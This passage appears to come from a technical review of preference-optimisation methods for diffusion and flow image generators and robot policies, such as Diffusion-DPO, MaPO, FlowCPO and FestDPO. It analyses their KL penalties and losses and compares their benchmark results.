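where the share of noise grows as t goes from 0 to T. A network predicts ε from the noisy image, the prompt and t, and training minimises the squared error of the prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

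Each step from noise to image is a random draw from a bell curve, so the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. But countless paths can end at the same image, and the image's probability is the total over all of them, which is hard to compute. A language model avoids this problem because it computes the probability of each token directly.

Wallace and colleagues dealt with the problem in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO. As Li, Xu and colleagues explain in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), the method replaces the reverse KL between two distributions of images with the reverse KL between two distributions of paths, which is at least as large. The DPO derivation then gives a loss that contains the log density ratio of a path. According to *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024),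 Jensen's inequality allows training on one random step at a time, and adding noise to the finished image replaces sampling the path the model would have taken.

Let E(y) be the policy's squared error in predicting the noise added to image y, and E_ref(y) the reference model's. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(−β × [(E(y_w) − E_ref(y_w)) − (E(y_l) − E_ref(y_l))]),

averaged over random steps and noise. A lower error stands for a higher probability. Training therefore makes the policy better than the reference model at denoising the preferred image, relative to how it does on the rejected one.

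Beta here includes the number of steps and a weighting factor, so its values look very large. Wallace and colleagues used 2,500, according to *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024). At that value, a difference of 0.001 in error becomes a difference of 2.5 in implicit reward.

### What becomes of the penalty

In principle, moving the penalty from images to paths does not change the ideal distribution of images if the reward depends only on the finished image. The best policy then changes how often it reaches each image but takes the same paths to it as the reference model.

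The later approximations matter more. Denoising error measures a lower bound on an image's log-probability, and the gap between the bound and the log-probability can change as the policy trains. Training can therefore reduce the loss by loosening the bound on a rejected image, without making the policy any less likely to generate that image.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the changes in the policy's error on the two images. If the error rises by 0.01 on the preferred image and by 0.03 on the rejected one, the loss falls, although the policy has become worse at denoising both. DPO on text has the same weakness.

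As in DPO on text, the reference model influences training only through the logistic function. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a simplified loss that omits this function and takes a weighted average of the expression in square brackets. E_ref then disappears from the gradient, and nothing in the loss stops the policy from increasing its error on rejected images without limit. The work nevertheless describes the policy as still anchored to the reference.

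### Other divergences for images

Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024) applied f-DPO to image models in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 under several penalties and scored the images it generated from 400 prompts. PickScore and ImageReward are networks trained to predict human preferences. The last column shows how similar the images are to each other, so a lower number means more variety.

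| Penalty | PickScore | ImageReward | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.91 | 0.173 | 0.805 |
| Reverse KL | 21.62 | 0.619 | 0.845 |
| Forward KL | 21.55 | 0.551 | 0.845 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 21.64 | 0.631 | 0.845 |

Jensen–Shannon also came first on the two other preference scores, and Sun and colleagues recommend it. Its lead over reverse KL on PickScore is 0.014, but the standard error of each average is about 0.06. Forward KL did not preserve variety on this measure, although it clearly did in Wang and colleagues' experiments on text. Other measures of variety gave mixed results.

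Li and colleagues kept the reverse KL penalty and changed how the policy fits the regularised optimum. They show that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises a forward KL from the optimum to the policy. Their method, DMPO, reverses the direction, as EXO does for language models, and uses the same loss with softened labels. The table gives PickScores, multiplied by 100, for three versions of Stable Diffusion. Supervised training imitates only the preferred images.

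| Starting model | Before training | Supervised | Diffusion-DPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.66 | 21.24 | 21.06 | 21.65 |
| XL | 22.03 | 22.24 | 22.56 | 22.64 |
| 3.5 Medium | 22.23 | – | 22.81 | 22.94 |

DMPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO is large for the oldest model and small for the two newer ones. For the first two models, Li and colleagues compared published Diffusion-DPO checkpoints with the best model from their own runs, so differences in training may account for some of the lead.

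Supervised training also beat Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model. The images in the dataset, Pick-a-Pic v2, came from an early version of Stable Diffusion XL and an improved version of 1.5, so imitating them clearly improved 1.5 but not XL. The origin of the data affected the ranking of the methods as much as the choice of loss did.

### Forward KL for robot policies

The strongest results for forward KL come from robotics. In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models that choose a robot's movements from its current state. They first trained a policy to imitate a large set of recorded behaviour, then used it as the reference model when training on pairs of movement sequences.

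Their penalty is β × KL(π_ref || π), which splits into two parts:

KL(π_ref || π) = average of log π_ref − average of log π,

with both averages over the reference model's outputs. The first part does not depend on the policy. Since the reference model closely imitates the recorded behaviour, the second can use the recordings instead of fresh samples. For a diffusion model, −log π is at most a constant plus a weighted denoising error. The penalty thus becomes the ordinary training loss on the original data:

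−log σ(ρ × [E(y_l) − E(y_w)]) + β × (average denoising error on the recordings).

The first term is a reference-free preference loss, and ρ sets the target gap in error. The penalty responds directly when the policy gets worse at denoising the recordings, unlike the reference terms in Diffusion-DPO.

In the final version, Shan and colleagues move the penalty inside the logistic function, which makes β easier to tune. This weakens the penalty somewhat, because a wide gap between the two sequences can now make up for a higher average error.

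In an illustration of the method, the reference model produces several clusters of points on a plane, and the reward increases steadily along one diagonal. Training with forward KL keeps most points inside the clusters, whereas training with reverse KL produces many points that have high rewards but lie outside every cluster.

This result probably comes from the practical loss, which trains the policy to imitate the recordings and to learn preferences only from sequences inside the data. The ideal policies do not explain it. Under reverse KL, the optimum shifts a cluster with standard deviation s by s²/β along the diagonal. With s = 1 and β = 0.2, this is five standard deviations, so a policy that leaves the clusters may be optimal. Forward KL has no optimum, because a policy could put 0.1 per cent of its probability ever further along the diagonal and gain unlimited reward while the penalty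 stayed near 0.001β.

The control tests used MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and D4RL, which includes simulated walking and hopping. The table shows the percentage change in success rate or score during preference training. A value of −100 means that the policy's success rate or score fell to zero.

| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 40 ± 4 | 22 ± 9 | −42 ± 26 |
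| Open a drawer | 47 ± 4 | 7 ± 3 | −74 ± 25 |
| Press a button | 59 ± 22 | 61 ± 21 | −100 ± 0 |
| Walker | 75 ± 5 | −89 ± 12 | −95 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 65 ± 13 | −34 ± 18 | −98 ± 1 |
| Half-cheetah | 15 ± 1 | −45 ± 54 | −101 ± 9 |

Forward KL did clearly better on five of the six tasks, and on the three D4RL tasks reverse KL left the policy worse than before. Shan and colleagues also tracked denoising errors on one task of each kind. Errors on both preferred and rejected sequences rose under reverse KL, but neither rose much under forward KL.

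This is good evidence for an explicit penalty but weaker evidence for choosing forward over reverse KL, because the comparison changed both. The reverse KL policy was trained with the Diffusion-DPO loss, in which the penalty appears only as a constant inside the logistic function. The forward KL policy had a separate term that trained it on the recordings throughout. To test direction alone, the reverse KL policy would also need an explicit penalty, computed on its own movements, as Song and colleagues' hybrid method does for text.

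The forward KL policy's advantage was less consistent against other methods. On the dataset with sparser comparisons, it opened the drawer in 91 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent for CPL, a DPO-style method with a simpler policy. But it picked objects from a bin in 76 per cent of attempts, compared with 83 per cent for CPL.

### Image models without a reference

Hong and colleagues argue that a reference model holds training back when people want something it rarely produces, such as pixel art from a model that favours photographs. Their method, MaPO, turns the denoising error E into a score,

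φ(y) = E(y) / (exp(E(y)) − 1),

which falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows. The loss is

E(y_w) − λ log σ(T × [φ(y_w) − φ(y_l)]).

As in ORPO, one term trains the model to imitate the preferred output and the other trains it to separate that output from the rejected one. With the usual T of 1,000, a score gap of 0.005 brings a pair's gradient weight below 0.01. The second term therefore stops having much effect soon after the policy ranks the pair correctly, while the first keeps the preferred images likely.

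The main test used 1,000 pairs of images per style, generated with Stable Diffusion XL, each pairing a cartoon or pixel-art image with a realistic one. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' images for 100 new prompts. It chose MaPO's over those from both Diffusion-DPO and supervised training more than 73 per cent of the time for cartoons and almost every time for pixel art. Diffusion-DPO did not learn the cartoon style even when its beta was lowered from 2,500 to as little as 50.

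On a safety dataset whose rejected images were sexual, GPT-4o judged MaPO's images safer than Diffusion-DPO's 87 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues suggest that DPO learns little here because the reference model already favours the safe images. That explanation doesn't fit the loss, because every DPO pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however strongly the reference model favours one side. A reference-free loss, by contrast, starts with a small weight on such pairs. The difference seems more likely to come from MaPO's imitation term or the scale of its score.

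MaPO and Diffusion-DPO perform similarly on general preferences. After training on Pick-a-Pic v2, MaPO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO for aesthetics (6.17 against 6.03) but lower on PickScore (22.5 against 22.7). Li and colleagues found the same split when they tested the published models. In June 2024, anonymous users of a public comparison site ranked MaPO 7th of 25 models and Diffusion-DPO 20th, two places below the untrained model. Dropping the reference model cut training time by 14.5 per cent and peak memory by 17.5 per cent.

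### Flow models

Many newer image and video generators use flow matching. They mix image and noise along a straight line, and the network predicts the velocity, the direction from image to noise. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) introduced FlowDPO, which replaces the noise prediction errors in Diffusion-DPO with velocity prediction errors.

In *FlowCPO*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) replace the signed difference between errors with a sum. Let v be the policy's velocity and v_old a slowly moving average of its past values. The method builds two velocities,

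v_old + m(v − v_old) and v_old − m(v − v_old),

and trains the first to match preferred images and the second, with a weight of λ, to match rejected ones. Because the second is a mirror image of the first, matching rejected images with it pushes the policy away from them. The loss can't fall below zero, whereas a simplified FlowDPO loss can fall forever.

There is no reference penalty, and the moving average provides only a weak anchor. Suppose the velocity v is a single number, and the correct velocity is 1 for preferred images and 0 for rejected ones. With m = 1 and λ = 1, the loss is lowest when v is 0.5 above v_old, the velocity from the moving average. But v_old then follows v upwards, so v keeps rising past 1. With λ = 0.1, v settles at 1.11. Han and colleagues found that training diverged at λ = 10, and they note that a loss bounded below does not guarantee stability. At their default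 λ of 1, the drift is presumably limited by how slowly the average moves and how long training lasts.

The comparison used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GenEval tests whether an image contains the requested objects and attributes, and the text score measures how accurately writing appears in the image. The training pairs came from the starting model in the first block of results and from other models in the second. All results use the same guidance setting, which controls how strongly generation follows the prompt.

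| Training pairs | Method | GenEval | Text | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Own images | Supervised | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Own images | FlowDPO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Own images | FlowCPO | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| Others' images | Supervised | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Others' images | FlowDPO | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Others' images | FlowCPO | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

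FlowCPO did best when the pairs came from the model's own images, but when they came from elsewhere, imitating the preferred images matched or beat it on two of the three scores. The two comparisons are not directly comparable, because in the first, each method also trained a separate model for each ability.

Han and colleagues present FlowCPO as a forward KL method and FlowDPO as an implicit reverse KL one, while Li and colleagues describe the closely related Diffusion-DPO as forward KL. Both labels are defensible, because FlowDPO inherits a reverse KL penalty towards the reference model, while Li and colleagues refer to the forward KL from the optimum to the policy. FlowCPO's forward KL runs from the preferred and rejected images to the model, so its success is not evidence about whether a penalty towards the reference should be forward or reverse.

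### Few-step generators

Some recent generators turn noise into an image in one or a few steps, and many of them have no chain of denoising steps from which to estimate a probability. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) keeps DPO's loss, reference model and reverse KL penalty, but estimates the probabilities from samples. For each prompt, it draws 12 images from the policy and 12 from the reference model. An output counts as likely if many of those samples lie close to it, and closeness depends on features that a separate image network extracts.

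Lee and colleagues prove that the loss approaches DPO's as the number of samples grows, but the proof gives little reason to expect a close match with only 12 samples. The samples must become dense at ever finer scales, and with 100 features, halving the scale requires about 10³⁰ times as many samples to keep the same density. The penalty also doesn't measure changes in the images that leave the features unchanged.

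The method nevertheless works well. After SDXL-Turbo was trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, human raters gave its images an average of 4.20 for matching the prompt and 3.86 for appearance, compared with 3.68 and 3.15 for the starting model and 3.77 and 3.29 for the better of two rival methods. Doubling the number of samples from 12 to 24 hardly changed the PickScore. On a generator of protein structures, FestDPO raised the share of a chosen structural element, the beta sheet, from 15 to 30 per cent, while the average similarity between generated proteins rose only from 0.281 to 0.292.

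A one-dimensional test tells us more about the effect of the divergence, because probability estimates are accurate there. Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of generator on pairs labelled under the Bradley–Terry model. All four came within a KL of about 0.003 of the regularised optimum and kept its separate modes. DPO can therefore find the right policy, and a reverse KL penalty can preserve several modes, when the probabilities are accurate and the data cover the outputs.

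### Do these results agree with those for language models?

Results on drift agree between text models and robot policies. In both, DPO with an implicit reverse KL penalty lets preferred and rejected outputs both become less likely. An explicit penalty helps in both, even though Song and colleagues used reverse KL and Shan and colleagues used forward KL. The results also agree for data from other models, where FlowCPO lost much of its advantage and χPO's guarantee weakens.

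SimPO removes the reference model and often beats DPO on chat benchmarks, but the robot policies trained without a penalty collapsed on every task. The methods differ in what else limits how much training changes the model. SimPO relies on a small learning rate and a short run, and MaPO trains the model to imitate the preferred images. The unpenalised robot policies had no imitation term, and their preference training evidently ran long enough to damage them.

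Single errors also do more harm in robot control than in text, where an odd word rarely ruins an answer. A bad movement can put a robot in a state that its training data never covered, where the next movement is likely to be worse. If each movement had a 1 per cent chance of causing an unrecoverable mistake, only about 8 per cent of 250-movement episodes would succeed. Staying close to recorded behaviour is therefore more valuable for robots.

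The penalty is also easier to enforce in simulated control tasks than in language models. Each action of the simulated hopper consists of only three numbers, and each MetaWorld task came with 2,500 recorded episodes of 250 steps. An average over such recordings can represent most of what the reference policy does. No dataset covers a language model's possible answers nearly as well, so the same penalty would leave far more room for outputs that nobody has checked.

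For images, the approximate probabilities make it hard to tell whether a result comes from the divergence or from the estimate. Text diffusion models could help separate these effects. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), a diffusion language model with up to 100 billion parameters, also uses DPO with a bound in place of the exact log-probability, and a beta of 0.1. Training such a model and an ordinary language model on the same pairs, each with several divergences, would show how much the approximation affects the results.
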